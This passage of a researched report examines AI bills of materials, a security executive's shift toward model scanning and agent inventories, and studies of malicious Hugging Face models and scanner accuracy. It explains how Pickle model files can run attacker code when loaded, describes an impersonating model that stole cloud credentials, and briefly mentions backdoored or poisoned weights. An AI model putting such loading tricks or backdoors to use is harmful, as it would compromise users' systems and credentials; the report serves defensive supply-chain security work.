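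This works for models that an organization trains itself. If it buys or downloads a model, it can get the log only if the developer kept one and is willing to share it. Even a complete log would not describe everything the system later does, because AI agents can use new tools and data while they run.

**Few organizations use the SBOMs they already have.** Friedman largely agrees. In June 2026 he told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that "we aren't using this data well enough". He complained that only one asset management tool could read SBOMs, and he mostly blamed companies that sell security software. He said much of the information in AI-BOMs has too little structure for software to analyze reliably, and he repeated a colleague's joke that it was "metadata poetry". He proposed feeding the data into the tools security teams use and writing requirements into purchasing documents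 and contracts.

Friedman was still making the point in November. *Software Transparency Is Changing* (Schleifer, 2026) introduces an interview in which he discussed why knowing what is inside software "is only the beginning", and how organizations should use SBOM data once they have it. Friedman advises companies in this field, including Spice Labs, so he has an interest in these documents being used. But he is also admitting a weakness in the policy he spent years promoting, which makes the criticism more credible.

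The podcast's host, Josh Bressers, works for Anchore, a company that sells an SBOM product. He saw signs of improvement: more customers were asking for SBOMs in contracts, and more security products included them. He also described an aircraft manufacturer whose suppliers refused its requests for SBOMs because their contracts did not require them. His account is secondhand, but it supports the part of Swanson's request that governments have been slowest to take up, because suppliers can ignore a voluntary standard when a customer has no contractual right to the document.

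## Swanson's position since 2024, from listing models to scanning them

Swanson still tells companies to start by finding out which AI models they have. But in his podcast interview and articles from 2025 and 2026, he doesn't call the resulting list a bill of materials or ask governments to require one. He talks more about later steps, especially scanning models for malicious code.

### Dehghanpisheh's AIBoM talk

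In 2024 the bill of materials was still a large part of Protect AI's pitch. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the company's co-founder and president, presented what he called an AIBoM in a short talk at the RSA security conference. According to Protect AI's *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*, the AIBoM would cover model and data dependencies, license risks, the training pipeline, the training data's origins, and "known and unknown vulnerabilities". The company again offered Radar as the way to produce one.

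Most of this matches the MLBOM Swanson had described to Congress. The promise about unknown vulnerabilities goes too far, because nobody can list an undiscovered flaw.

By March 2025, Protect AI's recommendations to the government had changed. *Securing U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its response to the White House's request for ideas for an AI action plan, recommended model scanning, red teaming (attacking a system as an adversary would), cryptographic signatures on models, and logs that nobody can alter. It called generally for more visibility into the AI supply chain but did not mention a bill of materials. For defense and intelligence systems, the company wanted strict validation and scanning of every model, with automatic blocking of those that failed.

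### The acquisition and Prisma AIRS

On April 28, 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it had agreed to buy Protect AI. It completed the purchase on July 22 and put Swanson in charge of product for Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform. The announcement, Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025), lists the combined companies' offerings: model scanning, posture management (checking settings and permissions), red teaming, runtime protection and security for AI agents. In October, Palo Alto Networks (2025) released Prisma AIRS 2.0, which it said completed the integration of Protect AI's technology.

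At an event in April, a company presenter had shown how the inventory fits into this platform. Prisma AIRS mapped a customer's models, applications and agents and identified two unscanned models. It scanned them, found that one could run an attacker's code when loaded, and blocked it. "But discovery is just a start," the presenter said, according to the transcript in *Palo Alto Networks at Hello Tomorrow* (2025), comparing discovery to telling someone their house has a leak. Swanson said at the same event that AI security "isn't just a one time check".

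### Swanson's account in January 2026

On Threat Vector, the podcast of his employer, Palo Alto Networks, Swanson says that security chiefs commonly guess they have 100 to 150 live models, when "the real answer is tens of thousands" (transcript, *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, 2026). He gives the example of a top-ten bank whose security team guessed that it had hundreds. The team messaged the bank's AI team and learned that there were about 93,000.

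These are Swanson's recollections of meetings with companies he didn't name, and his employer sells the software that finds the missing models. Part of the gap may also come from counting different things. On the podcast he asks about live models, but the totals he describes in *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?* come from scanning cloud storage, developers' computers and stores of packaged software. Such a scan could turn up old versions, duplicates and abandoned experiments. A bank that retrained 100 models every week and kept every copy would have 5,200 files after a year, with only 100 in use. Any of those files could still contain malicious code, but a bank with thousands of old copies has a smaller problem than one using thousands of unknown models to make decisions.

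His advice has several steps:

1. Find the AI. Security teams should check employees' browsers for outside AI tools, and search the company's storage for models it has built or downloaded.
2. Assess what turns up, by scanning models, red teaming applications and checking what each agent has permission to do.
3. Check inputs and outputs while an application runs, using the red team's results to decide what to block.

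The host asked for one thing a leader could do that quarter, and Swanson chose education, so that teams would talk to each other and catalog their AI. He described a call with a large software company whose researchers wanted to leave early because they only ran experiments. Their security colleagues then asked whether they used outside models, trained them on customer data and ran them in the company's cloud, and the answer each time was yes. An AI-BOM for those experiments would have recorded the outside models and the customer data used to train them.

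### Whether he still wants an AI-BOM

Swanson doesn't use the term "bill of materials" on the podcast, in his launch post for Prisma AIRS 2.0 or in *Are Enterprises Securing the Wrong Layer of AI?*, although he writes in the last of these that "You cannot protect what you cannot inventory". In Palo Alto Networks' *The Pilot Trap*, which the company's author page credits to him, he recommends securing the model, the application and the agent but doesn't mention an inventory.

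The inventory Swanson now describes contains less than the one he wanted in 2023. He asks companies to find out how many models they have, where those models are and how people use them. In the earlier example of the bank with mislabeled payments, the analyst would have learned from that list that the fraud model existed in several versions, but not which versions had been trained on the bad file.

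He doesn't ask for a legal requirement in any of these pieces either. His line that there should be "no AI in any enterprise without security of AI" is advice to companies. The omission is only weak evidence that he has changed his mind, since he was speaking to customers rather than lawmakers. Protect AI's White House submission is better evidence because it went to the government. However, "The Protect AI Team" signed it, so it shows the company's priorities while he was chief executive, not necessarily his own.

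Swanson's employer, Palo Alto Networks, still promotes AI bills of materials by name. Its unsigned guide, *What Is an AI-BOM (AI Bill of Materials)?*, recommends building one automatically during training and signing each version. The guide calls the concept "proven" but says that the tools and companies' ability to use them are "still catching up". It would exempt some experiments and prototypes, which Swanson in 2023 wanted to include, but it would not exempt models from outside sources. The company also uses the term "AI BOM" for a feature of Cortex Cloud, another of its products.

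### The fake health-company model

On the podcast Swanson described a model that an attacker had posted publicly under the name of a well-known health care and life sciences company. He said people had downloaded it tens of thousands of times. When someone loaded it in Amazon's cloud, it tried to steal their cloud credentials.

He named neither the company nor the model, so the story is hard to check. In his article, he says people downloaded some impersonating models "thousands of times", but that leaves the scale uncertain, and a download doesn't prove that anyone loaded the file.

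Suppose a hospital had downloaded this model and recorded it in an AI-BOM. The entry would list the model's name, its hash and the page it came from, and a separate inventory of machines would show where the hospital ran it. But if the hospital copied the supplier's name from the page, the entry would name the wrong company and look normal until someone exposed the fake.

Checking signatures could have exposed the impersonation. If the real company signed its models with a private key, the hospital could check each file against the company's public key, and the attacker's file would fail. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be unsafe, because an attacker could have tampered with it before the company signed.

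A scan examines the model file itself. Some model formats store instructions for rebuilding the model along with its weights, and loading the file runs them. The best known is Pickle, which comes with the Python programming language. An attacker can add an instruction that runs other code, such as a program that steals passwords, and a scanner looks for such instructions before anyone loads the file. Newer formats such as Safetensors store only data, which prevents this kind of attack.

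In *The Pilot Trap*, Swanson says companies should scan weights and datasets for backdoors and poisoning. Scanning for malicious code would not reveal a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor changes the model's answers without running any extra program. The independent tests described below measured only the detection of malicious code, so they don't support Swanson's broader claim.

### Malicious models and scanner accuracy

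In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between March 25 and May 5, 2026. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face, a rate of about one in 2,600. Two of the 41 were real-world malware, and one of these gave an attacker remote control of the victim's computer. It had gone undetected for three days and been downloaded 108 times when they found it.

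Ali and Case then ran four existing scanners on the 41 models and on an older collection of 252 harmless files and 84 files labeled malicious. ModelScan is Protect AI's free scanner. ModelShield, Ali and Case's own tool, runs each model and monitors what it does.

| Scanner | Share of the 41 malicious uploads caught | Misses among 84 files labeled malicious | False alarms among 252 harmless files |
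|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29% | 9 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 56% | 5 | 16 |
| Fickling | 80% | 82 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 93% | 2 | 91 |
| ModelShield | Found all 41 | 37 | 0 |

ModelScan did much worse on the new uploads than on the older collection, where it caught 75 of the 84. A scanner's score on known samples therefore does not reliably predict how it will handle new ones. ModelAudit caught the most new uploads of the four, but it also flagged more than a third of the harmless files.

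The comparison favors ModelShield because it counts only the 41 uploads that ModelShield found, not any it missed. ModelShield missed 37 files in the older collection. Of these, 23 did nothing harmful when run, such as only printing a message, and one contained no attack. The test did not include Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner, so ModelScan's results don't show how well the paid product works. In *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation*, Swanson (2025) says the paid product scans millions of models, detects more than 25 threat patterns and covers over 20 file formats. These company figures describe the product's reach but don't measure its accuracy.

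False alarms are also a serious problem. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found Pickle files in 9.3% of them. Hugging Face had marked 21 of the files "unsafe", but the researchers inspected all 21 by hand and found them harmless. Most were image-recognition models that used an ordinary Python function that attackers also use.

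They also tested scanners on these 21 files and on 685 harmless files for which Hugging Face had no valid scan result. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 files. ModelScan raised far fewer false alarms but could scan only about 70% of the test set. Since the researchers chose files that Hugging Face had flagged or failed to scan, PickleScan's false alarm rate on ordinary models may be lower. They too were presenting their own scanner.

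Even a low false-alarm rate would mean a lot of work for the bank with 93,000 models. ModelScan and PickleScan each flagged about 6% of the harmless files in Ali and Case's older collection. At that rate, the bank would get roughly 5,900 false alarms. If its files were malicious as often as the new Hugging Face uploads, only about 36 would be real threats. Both figures are probably too high, since the bank built some of the models itself and may store many in safer formats. An inventory that records each file's source and format would help, because the team could start with Pickle files from outside the bank.

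Protect AI's count of malicious models is larger. The company wrote in its White House submission that its researchers and others had identified "thousands" of models on Hugging Face containing attacks. That could be true of a site with millions of models, but the company did not say how many of the thousands someone had checked by hand. Given what Qin and colleagues found, the number of scanner warnings alone is not a reliable count of malicious models.

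*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major model-sharing site with built-in scanners, so a company that downloads models from other sites may have less protection and has more reason to scan them itself.

### Inventories of AI agents

Swanson now wants companies to list their AI agents as well as their models. An agent uses a model to carry out tasks in other software, such as updating customer records. On the podcast he called agents the biggest risk of 2026 because "we've given AI arms and legs". According to SiliconANGLE's *The agentic era* (2026), he told analysts in March that organizations are "blind to what AI does", even if they monitor what it says.

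Prisma AIRS 2.0 was meant to find every agent in a company's cloud services and business software, including inactive ones that still had access. Version 3.0, released in March 2026, also looks for agents on employees' computers and checks them for excessive permissions. Info-Tech Research Group describes it as a single inventory of a company's agents.

This inventory needs different information from a model's AI-BOM. At the April 2025 event, the presenter showed a sales agent that had permission to change and delete customer records in Salesforce. A list of its training data would not have included that permission. The security team needed to know which accounts the agent could use and what it could do with them. An administrator can also change those permissions without retraining the model or releasing a new version, so an inventory updated only with each release would soon be wrong.

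A vendor can list agents without dropping the bill of materials. Cisco, a competitor, sells an "AI BOM" that covers models, agents and the tools agents use, and also offers it as open source.
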